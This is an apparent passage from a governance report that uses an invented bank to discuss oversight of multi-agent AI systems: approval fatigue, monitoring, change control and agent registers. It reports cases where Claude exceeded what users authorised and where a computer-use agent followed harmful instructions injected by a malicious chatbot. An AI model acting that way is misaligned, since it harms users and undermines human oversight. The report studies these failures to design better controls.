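Shared weaknesses also make checks less effective. Two reviewing agents that each miss 10% of bad refunds would both miss only 1% if their errors were independent, but two copies of the same model might both miss nearly 10%. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes using redundancy and consensus to make agents reliable, which would work best if their errors were independent. In a comparison of more than 350 models cited by Reid and colleagues, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

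In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared how much a factual error reduces accuracy when it is in the input that all the agents share and when it is in only one agent's input. They tested three Qwen models on questions that required facts from several documents, with the agents arranged in six kinds of workflow. The shared error reduced average accuracy by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with about 2 to 4 points for the error in one agent's input.

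The largest model was the most accurate when no errors were present, but its accuracy still fell by 21 to 33 points in every multi-agent workflow when the shared input contained an error. The comparison partly reflects how many agents received the error, and the agents were answering questions rather than making payments. Still, the result is a good reason for the bank to check information before several agents use it.

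Errors can also pass through several steps before anyone notices them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs and found a median of five recorded steps between the original error and its first visible symptom. Often, one agent formed a false belief and sent it to another, which acted on it. Invented facts tended to surface sooner than misread information. Because the study included only failures, it can't be used to estimate how often agents fail, but it suggests that checking only the final output would make the cause hard to find.

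Most research on these problems has classified failures rather than measured how often they occur. The 2025 study *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* sorted them into 14 types. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) bases its classification on discussions that ended in a wrong answer. That classification doesn't fully cover agents that rely heavily on tools or communicate mainly through shared files, as many office agents do.

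The Gradient Institute, whose researchers also wrote the 2026 report for the Australian government, published an earlier analysis that is more useful for planning a review. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, identify six ways in which agents can fail together. The last column applies them to the invented bank:

| Failure | What happens | Example at the bank |
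|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | Agents build on an earlier agent's mistake | The search agent misreads a $10.50 fee as $105, and the refund agent pays $105 |
| Communication failure | Agents interpret a message differently | "Resolved" means "answered" to one agent and "refunded" to another |
| Monoculture collapse | Similar models share a weakness | Every agent misreads the same date format |
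| Conformity bias | Agents reinforce each other's errors | A reviewer accepts a refund because two other agents support it |
| Deficient theory of mind | An agent makes wrong assumptions about what another knows or will do | The enquiry agent assumes that the refund agent will check the customer's identity |
| Mixed motives | Agents pursue conflicting goals | One agent offers refunds to close complaints, while another blocks them to protect revenue |

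Reid and colleagues conclude that agents that are safe individually may not be safe together. They recommend testing the whole system in simulations and then in increasingly realistic settings, deliberately introducing faults to expose rare failures. They also suggest multiplying the failure rate in a simulation by a safety factor. If the bank saw errors in 1% of simulated refunds and chose a factor of three, it would plan for errors in 3% of real refunds. The right factor depends on how realistic the bank judges the simulation to be.

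The analysis is guidance rather than an experiment, and its examples are hypothetical. It assumes that one organisation controls every agent, and it leaves that organisation to judge how severe each failure would be. The bank would therefore still need its own tiers to decide which failures matter most.

### Agents from outside vendors

The assumption that one organisation controls every agent often fails when a company buys software with agents built in. The pharmaceutical company MSD therefore restricts each vendor's agents to that vendor's platform by default. According to IMDA, MSD reasons that vendors have tested their agents within their own platforms but may not have thoroughly tested them across several. The standards for connecting platforms are also immature.

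At the bank, this rule would let a calendar vendor's agent schedule a meeting but not send anything to the payment system. The bank could then approve the calendar agent without tracing every route to a refund. But the rule would also block some useful work between platforms. Employees might copy text between systems by hand, which would bring back the same errors if they didn't read it carefully. MSD's account has no figures on incidents avoided or work lost.

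Containment also doesn't cover agents that belong to customers. Reid and colleagues warn that a company may think its agent is talking to a person when it is talking to that person's agent. The bank can't inspect the customer's agent or limit its tools, so it should treat everything the agent sends as untrusted and apply the same checks it would apply to a message from the customer.

### One broad agent or several narrow ones

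Splitting work among agents narrows each agent's permissions most when the jobs need very different access, as summarizing meetings and issuing refunds do. It narrows them much less when a bank splits one job among a planner, a writer and an editor that all use the same files.

Each split also adds a handoff where information can change or disappear. In Ma and colleagues' contract scenario, the multi-agent workflows were worse at detecting the decisive problem than the same models reviewing the contract alone. This is only one task, and a single reviewer with access to everything would have been a larger security risk. None of these studies compares a broad agent with several narrow ones on both the quality of ordinary work and the harm from mistakes or attacks.

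It seems best to separate agents where their permissions differ substantially, and otherwise to keep handoffs to a minimum. Reid and colleagues suggest asking first whether a fixed workflow could do the job without an autonomous agent. For the bank, this favours a separate agent for meeting summaries, with no connection to refunds. The head of payments can publish the list of refundable fees directly.

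The enquiry agent still needs a way to pass refund requests to the refund agent. It could send only the customer and fee identifiers, and the refund agent could look up the rest. A customer with an unusual complaint might then have to explain it twice, because the refund agent wouldn't see the earlier conversation.

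## Should human oversight lower the tier, and does it work?

Suppose the invented bank has a clerk approve every refund before the agent pays it. In the US, the OCC says a bank may base its risk classification partly on the degree of human oversight, so the clerk could move refunds out of the high tier. The European Commission's draft guidelines rule this out for the EU's high-risk class because, as the law firm Arthur Cox notes, human involvement can't change a system's purpose.

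EU law wouldn't class refunds as high-risk with or without a clerk, but the bank could still apply the Commission's reasoning to its own tiers.

### Inherent and residual tiers

The disagreement is largely about whether a tier should measure inherent risk, before any controls, or residual risk, after them. Suppose the agent handles 2,000 refunds a day, 1% of them are wrong, and each wrong refund costs the bank $100. The inherent loss is $2,000 a day. If the clerk catches 90% of the wrong refunds, the residual loss is $200 a day.

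A bank that sets tiers by inherent risk would leave refunds in the high tier. The clerk would be one of the controls that the tier requires, so the bank couldn't remove her without breaking its own rules. A bank that sets tiers by residual risk might move refunds to the medium tier and drop other controls, such as independent validation. It would then depend on the 90% figure, which is a guess. If the clerk stopped reading the requests, the loss would rise back towards $2,000 a day, but the tier would still be medium.

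Residual tiers can also lead to the circular reasoning that the Commission's draft avoids. A bank could put refunds in the medium tier because of the clerk, then decide that a medium-tier use doesn't need a clerk. The OCC presumably doesn't intend this, and its examiners can use their judgment, but a bank that copied the OCC's approach into its own policy would have to deal with the problem.

The best argument for the OCC's approach is that oversight partly determines how much the bank delegates to the agent. An agent doesn't need a payment tool if it only drafts a request and a clerk looks up the fee and enters the payment herself. That agent is less risky than one that pays whenever the clerk clicks "approve". But an inherent tier can already reflect this difference, because the two agents have different permissions.

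Another objection to inherent tiers is that the bank gets no credit for hiring the clerk, but that credit can come from a separate decision. The head of payments might accept the use only because the clerk reduces the residual risk, or raise the $200 cap once there is good evidence that she catches mistakes. It therefore seems best for the bank to record both risks, using the inherent risk to set the required controls and the residual risk to decide whether to run the agent.

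### Forms of oversight

According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC uses "human-in-the-loop" for review and approval before anyone uses an output or the agent carries out an action. "Human-on-the-loop" means active monitoring by someone with the authority and practical ability to intervene. Checking a record the next day is neither, because the reviewer can no longer prevent the action. At the bank, the options for refunds would be:

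| Form | What the clerk does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | Approves all 2,000 refunds before payment | Takes many hours and is very repetitive |
| Approval at checkpoints | Approves refunds above $50 and unusual requests | Wrong refunds below $50 go through |
| Live monitoring | Watches refunds as they happen and can pause the agent | The agent may pay faster than she can react |
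| Review afterwards | Checks a sample of yesterday's refunds | The bank has already paid |

The OCC suggests operating volume as one factor in choosing between them. If a proper check takes two minutes, checking 2,000 refunds a day takes about 67 hours, which requires more than eight full-time clerks. If only one refund in ten is above $50, a single clerk can check those in under seven hours.

IMDA suggests four kinds of action for which organisations could require approval:

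- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, making a final decision in healthcare or law, or doing something that may create liability;
- irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments;
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median;
- actions that users want to approve themselves, such as purchases above an amount they choose.

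If the bank applied the list literally, a person would have to approve every reply to a customer, since sending communications counts as irreversible. Answering account questions would then take about as long as it did before the bank had an agent. The bank would do better to treat the list as actions that may need approval. It might require approval for refunds above $50 and for a customer's fifth refund in a month, and let ordinary replies go out unreviewed.

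IMDA recommends keeping the approval request short and making the risk clear, instead of including long logs. For complex work, a person may need to edit the agent's plan, and for high-risk actions the organisation can require a written reason before the person approves or rejects. IMDA also warns that a model's written reasoning may not accurately explain what it did. The bank's request should therefore show the clerk the two charges in the ledger, not just the agent's account of them. If no clerk is available, the refund should wait, because IMDA advises denying actions by default when the approval process fails.

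### What people do with approval requests

Some of the most detailed data on approvals comes from Anthropic, which sells the coding agent Claude Code. Until recently, Claude Code by default asked users to approve each command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%.

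A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97% of commands were harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve 97% of all commands. Measuring whether people notice bad commands requires knowing which commands are bad.

Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers, recruited through a research vendor, worked on a coding task in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time. Auto mode, in which a classifier decides whether each action may go ahead, blocked 89% of the same commands.

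Anthropic's published totals are enough to work out how often the testers and the classifier missed the same command:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

In this experiment, an inattentive person added almost nothing to the automated check. If every command had needed approval from both a tester and auto mode, the number stopped would have risen from 937 to 943. The testers caught about 15% of the commands that auto mode also blocked, but only 5% of those it missed.

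The testers rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The drop may overstate the effect of fatigue, because testers who clicked through quickly could have seen more requests. But the bank's clerk would reach her fiftieth refund in under two hours, even at two minutes each. At the testers' overall rejection rate, she would stop fewer than three of the day's 20 wrong refunds, and the bank would still lose about $1,730.

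Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. Among those that its safety pipeline had flagged, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of auto mode sessions contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because it covers only flagged sessions, a model graded the harm, and people who chose manual approval may have been doing different work.

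Some people avoid approval requests. Nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let certain commands run without approval, and 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skipped permission checks. If a bank required approval for everything, its employees could also push for ways to skip it, though they may have less power to change the settings.

Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented, compared with 3% of individual requests. One explanation is that a plan gives people something worth thinking about. But users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the figure doesn't show that they would notice a dangerous step.

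### From approving to monitoring

Experienced users seem to supervise Claude Code differently from beginners, rather than just supervising it less. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

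Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching the agent and intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. The data also doesn't show whether they intervene before or only after a harmful action.

People also seem to be less involved in complex work. Anthropic examined 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents and used Claude to judge whether a person was involved in each. It found some human involvement in 87% of the calls for the simplest tasks and 67% of those for the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes judged that a person was involved when none was.

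Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, an organisation that required approval only for irreversible actions would interrupt a reviewer eight times per 1,000 calls, which leaves time to read each request. The rate would be much higher for the bank's refund agent, because its main task is paying out money.

Anthropic argues that rules requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily improving safety. It has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells agents that are more useful when they run without interruption. Still, its experiment supports the claim fairly well for long series of routine requests.

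The classifier can't fully replace a careful person either. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had exceeded what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it might count a request to "clean up" some code as permission to overwrite its history. Anthropic says auto mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still recommended that users review such changes themselves.

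An organisation can have software handle routine cases and pass a few to a person. Claude Code, for example, goes back to asking the user for approval when auto mode blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The bank could let code approve a refund when the ledger shows an obvious duplicate charge, and send the clerk only the cases that code can't settle.

### Whether the coding results apply to a bank

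Nearly all the evidence here on individual approvals comes from programming, and it may not transfer to other work. Anthropic points out that people can test software by running it, while checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort. Approval could therefore be harder outside programming.

The clerk who approves refunds might catch more or fewer mistakes than the testers did. She might catch more because a duplicate charge is easier to understand than a long computer command, and because she is accountable to an employer, whereas the testers were not working on their own projects. She might catch fewer because she would be approving nearly identical requests all day. The bank shouldn't assume that she will catch 13.6% or 90% of mistakes until it has measured how many she catches.

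### Measuring whether the clerk is paying attention

IMDA recommends that organisations track the *override rate*, how often people reject or modify an agent's actions. A low rate may mean that people are approving everything by habit. IMDA also suggests tracking response times, since very quick approvals may indicate fatigue or *automation bias*, the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially after it has worked well. Comparing reviewers can also help. If four clerks each reject 1% to 2% of refunds and a fifth rejects none in a month, somebody should check the fifth clerk's decisions.

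The override rate can be misleading. If 1% of refunds are wrong, a clerk who catches every mistake rejects 1% of refunds. A clerk who rejects 1% at random has the same override rate but catches almost none of the mistakes. Short response times are more informative than long ones. Nobody can check the ledger in two seconds, but a ten-minute response may only mean the clerk was away from her desk.

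The bank could measure its clerks' catch rate more accurately by repeating Anthropic's experiment on a small scale. It could plant 100 wrong refunds among the 40,000 or so that its clerks see in a month, and use software to cancel any planted ones that a clerk approves. If the clerks caught 80, the estimated catch rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 71% to 87%. The planted mistakes would need to resemble real ones, or the clerks might learn to recognise which were planted.

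The recruitment software company X0PA told IMDA that recruiters and hiring managers make the decisions at shortlisting and final selection. They see the agent's matching scores and the reasons for its rankings, can override its recommendations, and are trained to spot its likely mistakes, such as misreading an unusual career path. These are sensible precautions, but X0PA's account includes no override rates or other evidence that people catch the mistakes.

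The bank could estimate its residual risk properly if it measured the catch rate. It would still be wise to leave refunds in the high tier, because the rate could fall again as soon as the clerks got busier.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

A pilot in Utah reduces human review in stages. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes an AI from Nolla Health that can issue new acne prescriptions, but only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

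The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) sets the legal terms of Nolla's pilot. It lasts 12 months from the pilot's start and relaxes certain rules only for the services in Nolla's proposal. All parties must sign a written approval for any change to the proposal. The agreement also states that it is not a state endorsement or approval of Nolla's use of AI, so "approved" in news reports means only that Utah has allowed the pilot.

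Nolla's terms of service can't disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm that the AI's outputs cause. This is an important safeguard because it keeps the company responsible for mistakes after physicians stop reading every prescription.

The first 100 patients can establish less than one might expect. Suppose, purely as an illustration and not as a result of the pilot, that physicians find no serious errors among them. If the true rate of serious errors is *p* and errors are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is 2.95%, so the upper 95% bound on the error rate is about 3%. Longer error-free runs would give these bounds:

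| Patients without a serious error | Upper 95% bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% |
| 500 | 0.60% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

If the AI later treated 10,000 patients a year, a 3% rate would mean about 300 serious errors annually. The real rate could be far lower, but 100 cases are too few to show that.

The calculation also assumes that the physicians notice every serious error and that later patients resemble the first 100. If physicians noticed only half the errors, the bound would rise to about 6%, and if they noticed as small a share as the coding testers did, it would rise to 22%. A physician reviewing an acne prescription probably catches a much larger share than the testers did, particularly when there are only 100 patients, but the number of clean cases means little without a rough idea of what share of errors the reviewers catch.

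The range of treatments matters as well. In a Utah pilot, an AI from the company Doctronic already renews prescriptions for 192 drugs. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, by the law firm Dinsmore, instead describes a review of the first 250 renewals in each drug class, followed by a random sample of about 10%.

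If 250 patients had one prescription each, spread evenly over 192 drugs, physicians would see most drugs only once or twice. Counting by drug class would produce much better evidence about each kind of prescription. Nolla's list is short, so 100 patients similarly give physicians more cases of each treatment.

Physician review may become rarer in such programmes. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* that three new pilots could eventually let AI provide care plans and medications without human review.

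A weekly sample can miss occasional errors for weeks. Suppose the AI writes 400 prescriptions a week, four contain a serious error, and a physician checks 20 at random. The sample has only about a 19% chance of including any of the four, so finding one would take more than five weeks on average. By then the AI would have made over 20 such errors. The short list of treatments limits the harm from prescriptions that nobody reads.

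## When does a change or a new use need fresh approval?

In Utah's pilot, any change to Nolla's proposal needs written approval. Most workplace agents change with far less formality. Suppose the invented bank approved its agent in January for meeting summaries, account questions and refunds. By December, the bank could in effect be running a different agent that does different jobs, even though no one had approved anything since January.

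### How an agent leaves its approval

An engineer might connect the agent to the staff calendar so that it can book follow-up meetings. This seemingly small convenience lets the agent change records, which its ceiling prohibits.

The vendor might also update the model without changing the product name. The agent keeps its instructions and permissions but may follow them differently. An update can improve one behaviour while making another worse, as happened with GPT-6.2 Astra.

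Memory changes an agent more gradually. An agent that saves notes from each meeting might hold notes from 1,000 meetings after a year, including one about a dismissal and another about a takeover, and the risk would have built up over that time rather than on any particular day.

New users can have different habits. Employees at a newly opened office might skip meetings and rely on the summaries, whereas the original users attended and could spot mistakes.

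A new use is hardest to notice when it needs no new access. For example, a manager asks the agent which of her staff contributed least to this month's meetings. The agent already has the transcripts, so no permission check stops her, although the bank's approval prohibits using summaries to appraise staff. If the bank bought the agent and operates in the EU, this use could also give the bank a provider's duties under Article 25 of the AI Act.

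The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), written for public-sector teams, warns that AI systems have "no 'final version' to validate against". It says that model updates and changes in data inputs or context of use can create unforeseen risks, so it recommends reassessing risks throughout a system's life.

### Singapore's triggers and grades

IMDA advises organisations to decide in advance which events start a review. It gives four kinds of trigger:

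- technical, such as a model update or a modified tool;
- environmental, such as a shift in domain or a change in the business context;
- performance, such as anomalous behaviour or worse results;
- regulatory, meaning a change in compliance requirements.

IMDA also suggests three grades of change. Minor changes, such as refining a prompt, may get a lighter review. Material changes, such as a model update or an adjustment to the agent's autonomy, may need a full governance review. Critical changes affect high-stakes decisions and may require an immediate reassessment of the risk.

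This is one reasonable way to apply the scheme to the bank's five changes:

| Change | Trigger | Grade | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees at a new office start using meeting summaries | Environmental | Minor | A note, if they have the same rights and hold similar meetings |
| An engineer adds the calendar tool | Technical | Material | A review of meeting summaries and of the agent's ceiling; the tier can stay low because bookings are easy to undo |
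| The vendor updates the model | Technical | Material, but critical for refunds | A review of all three uses, starting with refunds; the tiers stay the same unless the review finds new risks |
| The agent accumulates confidential notes from 1,000 meetings | None that clearly applies | Material | A new, high tier for meeting summaries, unless the bank deletes the notes |
| Managers use summaries to appraise staff | Environmental | Critical | A separate use with its own high tier, or an end to the practice |

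The triggers don't cover the accumulated notes, because nobody updated a model or modified a tool, and the agent's performance may even have improved. The bank would probably notice the problem only at a scheduled review, which is a good reason to give every approval an expiry date.

Changes of the same type can also need different grades. Rewording a prompt so that summaries list decisions first is minor. Deleting the sentence that tells the agent not to give investment advice is also a prompt edit, but it removes one of the limits on how the agent answers account questions. The bank should therefore grade a change by what it could affect, and use the higher grade when two seem to apply.

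Someone also has to notice the change or new use that requires fresh approval. According to IMDA, the PwC Singapore team that builds the report-drafting system monitors for model changes and manages updates itself, instead of leaving this to users. The invented bank could also run a fixed set of test cases every night, which might reveal an update the vendor hadn't announced.

Full reviews soon take up a lot of staff time. Suppose the bank with ten agents and 40 uses has two models, each of which supports 20 uses and is updated six times a year. Reviewing every affected use after every update would mean 240 reviews a year. At two working days each, these would occupy more than two full-time employees, not counting reviews of new tools or new jobs.

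### A register of agents and uses

The bank can't review the affected uses if it doesn't know what they are. IMDA recommends a central list of agent identities, which helps prevent *agent sprawl*, in which agents multiply without central management. But this list would include the bank's agent only once, so it wouldn't show that a model update affects both meeting summaries and refunds.

The bank therefore needs one entry for the agent and a separate entry for each use. These might look like this:

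| Entry | Owner | Tier | Limits | Expires after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | Technical team | Ceiling: up to high | Model version, list of tools, $200 refund cap, no document search in sessions with the public | 12 months |
| A: meeting summaries | Head of operations | Low | Transcripts and related documents; messages to invitees only | 12 months |
| B: account questions | Head of customer service | Medium | One logged-in customer's account; no changes to records | 6 months |
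| C: refunds | Head of payments | High | Recorded fees only; payment to the same customer's account | 3 months |

The separate entries keep shared facts in one place. When the vendor updates the model, the technical team changes the agent's entry and notifies all three owners. When the head of payments wants to lower the refund cap for new customers, only the refund entry has to change.

The UK toolkit includes a workbook for recording identified risks, their assessment and the actions to treat them. Teams can use an existing risk register instead if it keeps mitigations and owners visible. The Government Digital Service also encourages departments to keep a central log of AI risks and share it. A risk log complements a register of uses but can't replace it, because a use that nobody has assessed has no entries in the log.

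Spreadsheets go out of date, so the register works best if the software that grants permissions reads from it. An expired or missing entry would then block access. This makes expiry a structural control, but it could also stop refunds because the head of payments was on holiday and nobody renewed the entry. The bank could warn owners a month before expiry and name a deputy who can renew. Automatic renewal would be easier but would defeat the purpose of an expiry date.

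### Which tests carry over to a new use

Suppose the bank wants the agent to send customers reminders of their appointments, which is within its ceiling. The new use needs its own approval, but the bank doesn't have to start testing from scratch. IMDA advises testing whether an agent completes the task accurately, follows policy, calls tools correctly and copes with errors and unusual cases. Some of those results depend on the job and others don't:

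| Test | What to do for appointment reminders |
|---|---|
| The payment tool rejects any account but the customer's own | Reuse the result if the tool's software hasn't changed |
| Logging and emergency shutdown work | Reuse the result, after checking that the new use is connected to both |
| The agent resists prompt injection | Reuse the attacks, but run them again with text hidden in appointment notes |
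| Reminders have the right customer, date and time | Write new tests |
| The agent doesn't refuse legitimate requests | Write new tests |
| The agent's permissions are safe in combination | Repeat for the whole agent |
| Refunds and account questions still work | Repeat on a sample, because new instructions or tools could affect them |

After a model update, the bank can reuse nearly all its test cases but must rerun most of them, since the old results describe the old model. Tests of structural controls are the main exception. If the payment software rejected other people's accounts last month, it will still do so whichever model makes the request. An organisation that puts more of its limits in software therefore has less to retest after each update.

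Some evidence suggests that tests from one use can miss problems in another. Google and three Singapore government bodies, including IMDA, tested computer-use agents, which operate a screen as a person would, in several possible public-sector jobs. When testing the safety of other companies' chatbots, the agent handled varied languages and formats well but had trouble copying long responses accurately because it relied on screenshots. When helping people apply for social assistance, it often included personal details that the application didn't need, a problem that a test of copying accuracy would not have revealed.

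Attacks also depended on the agent's job. The safety-testing agent had to talk to unfamiliar chatbots, so the testers based the attack on a malicious chatbot that put harmful instructions in its replies. In some cases the agent followed such instructions and went to an arbitrary web address. IMDA's account doesn't include failure rates, but these cases are still a good reason to repeat prompt-injection tests for each use.

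### Approving changes in advance

An organisation can avoid some reviews by approving planned changes in advance, along with the tests they must pass. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer normally needs a new submission before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. With a *predetermined change control plan*, the manufacturer describes future changes in its original submission, and the FDA reviews them together with the device.

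The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), from August 2025. It recommends the same three parts as the FDA's 2024 version, which describes them in detail. The last column of this table applies them to model updates for the bank's refunds:

| Part of the plan | What the FDA recommends | At the invented bank |
|---|---|---|
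| Description of modifications | A limited number of specific, testable changes, with the reason for each, how often they will happen, and whether software makes them automatically | Move to the vendor's next model version, at most six times a year, with the same tools and limits |
| Modification protocol | Methods for managing data, retraining the model, evaluating performance and releasing the update, with pass marks set in advance | Run 1,000 past refund cases that engineers haven't used to adjust the agent; keep the old version available; notify the owners |
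| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their cumulative effect | Compare errors by type of fee and customer; check whether a recent change to the prompt makes the update riskier |

The guidance isn't binding, and manufacturers can choose not to have a plan. But a plan authorised by the FDA covers only the changes it describes. Manufacturers have to implement those changes exactly as the plan specifies, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in a legal alert on the August version of the guidance. If a significant change departs from the plan, the manufacturer will probably need a new submission. Revising the plan itself generally requires one too.

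The FDA also recommends that manufacturers commit to recording the failure and not making the change if a test fails. They may test again if they find that the cause was unrelated to the plan. This commitment removes the temptation to lower a pass mark after seeing the result.

Another useful rule is that manufacturers should compare a modified device with both the previous version and the original. Suppose the bank let each model update be up to half a percentage point less accurate than the one before. Six updates that each lost the full half point would lower accuracy by three points, which at 2,000 refunds a day would mean 60 more wrong refunds every day. Each update would pass a comparison with the version before it, but the second would already fail a comparison with the original.

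### Where the comparison with medical devices fails

A plan like the FDA's can't cover new uses, which are the main source of trouble for a multi-use agent, because the changes in it must keep the device within its intended use. For example, a manufacturer might plan to support another brand of scanner, or to retrain the model for a group of patients within the original population. At the bank, the equivalent would be a new format for meeting transcripts. Using those transcripts to appraise staff would need fresh approval, however many tests the agent passed.

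The bank also has less control over its model than the FDA's guidance generally assumes. A manufacturer that retrains its own model can describe the new data and the method. The bank may learn only that the vendor has released a new version, so it has to rely almost entirely on testing. If the vendor retires the old version, the bank may have to suspend refunds until the new one passes its tests.

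Results are harder to judge as well. Testers can compare a device's readings of scans with an agreed diagnosis, but many account questions have no single correct answer. Behaviour can also change without any change to the software. The *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report*, by the UK medicines regulator MHRA, notes that data and deployment context shape the outputs of many modern AI systems. A plan that lists only software changes would miss deployment to a new office where employees rely on summaries of meetings they didn't attend.

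Finally, the FDA is independent of the manufacturers whose plans it reviews, but the bank would be approving its own plans. Someone other than the use's owner should set the pass marks, because the owner wants the update to go ahead.

The FDA has not settled how to handle these problems in medicine either. Most of the submissions with plans that it had reviewed by 2024 were for machine-learning devices. MedTech Dive reported after August 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. In August 2026 the agency opened a consultation on a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it says is neither draft nor final guidance. Comments closed on 19 October.

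The consultancy Innolitics reports in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* that, under the approach discussed, a manufacturer would retest a modified device on the same capabilities as before, and could use a change control plan to do so. The discussion paper also includes separate questions about updates to another company's model and about whether AI agents could do some of the monitoring after a device goes on sale.

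For the bank, advance approval is most useful for model updates and other routine changes within an existing use. The bank would still have to test 240 combinations of update and use each year, but software could run most of the tests. People would need to meet only when a test failed or an update did something the plan hadn't covered.

### GovTech's phased release

An organisation can also approve an agent in stages, as Utah did with Nolla's. The Singapore agency GovTech did this with coding assistants, releasing Windsurf and the agent mode of GitHub Copilot internally in October 2025 and adding Claude Code in April 2026. Before the release, it tested the assistants for common failures and attacks and put controls in place.

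The first phase had three restrictions. Only GovTech employees could use the assistants, since the agency could train a small group of developers more easily than the whole government. These employees could use the assistants only on systems that were not critical infrastructure and had lower levels of data access. The assistants also couldn't connect to MCP servers, programs that give an agent outside tools and data through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol.

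During that phase, GovTech built the safeguards the next one would need. It set up central logging and monitoring, and tried out a way for developers to reach an approved list of MCP servers from an isolated environment. Testers then attacked these safeguards to see whether they worked.

The second phase was just beginning in June 2026. GovTech planned to extend the assistants to developers in other agencies, then to outside vendors and contractors. GovTech's own developers would get access to MCP servers first, starting with the design tool Figma. Others, such as the code platform GitLab, would follow according to demand and risk. New users would therefore start with familiar capabilities, while experienced users tried the new ones. This seems wise, because if GovTech added new users and new capabilities together, it would be harder to tell which had caused a problem.

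Much of what GovTech learned concerned friction. It had to fix network settings. It also found that constant approval requests tired people, so it let users choose a sandbox built into their operating system, where the agent can run some commands without asking. It replaced a complicated local set-up for MCP connections with the coding tools' own sandboxes and a gateway managed by Cloudflare, where available.

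These changes made the controls easier to use, and developers are less likely to work around controls that don't slow them down. But the revised controls needed testing as much as a new tool would. IMDA's account doesn't give the number of incidents or the results GovTech required before starting the second phase. The bank could copy the order of the stages but would have to set its own conditions for moving between them.

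### Unregistered agents and unapproved uses

A register covers only the agents that people add to it. IMDA warns about agent sprawl but gives no figures. The Cloud Security Alliance survey and the Deloitte report mentioned earlier suggest that many registers would be incomplete, but neither counts unregistered agents or unapproved uses, and neither comes from an official or academic body.

The bank can estimate how many agents it has by comparing two searches. Suppose network logs reveal 60 agents, a confidential staff survey reveals 40, and 24 appear in both. The survey found 24 of the 60 agents in the logs, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the bank's agents, the total is 40 divided by 0.4, or 100. The two searches together found 76, so about 24 agents remain undiscovered.

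This method assumes that appearing in one search doesn't make an agent more or less likely to appear in the other. But both searches could easily miss an agent that an employee runs on a personal laptop and doesn't want to mention, so the true total is probably higher than the estimate.

To find unapproved uses of a registered agent, the bank would need to look at what people ask it to do. If 2% of requests to the meeting agent are for appraising staff, a random sample of 150 requests has about a 95% chance of including at least one. The bank would need to limit who reads the sample, because the requests may be confidential.

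If the bank punishes everyone who admits to an unapproved use, employees will stop answering the survey. The first time an employee does this, the bank would usually do better to stop the use, find out what the employee needed, and consider approving a version of it. Twenty people independently using the meeting agent to draft project plans may have found a good use that nobody has reviewed yet.
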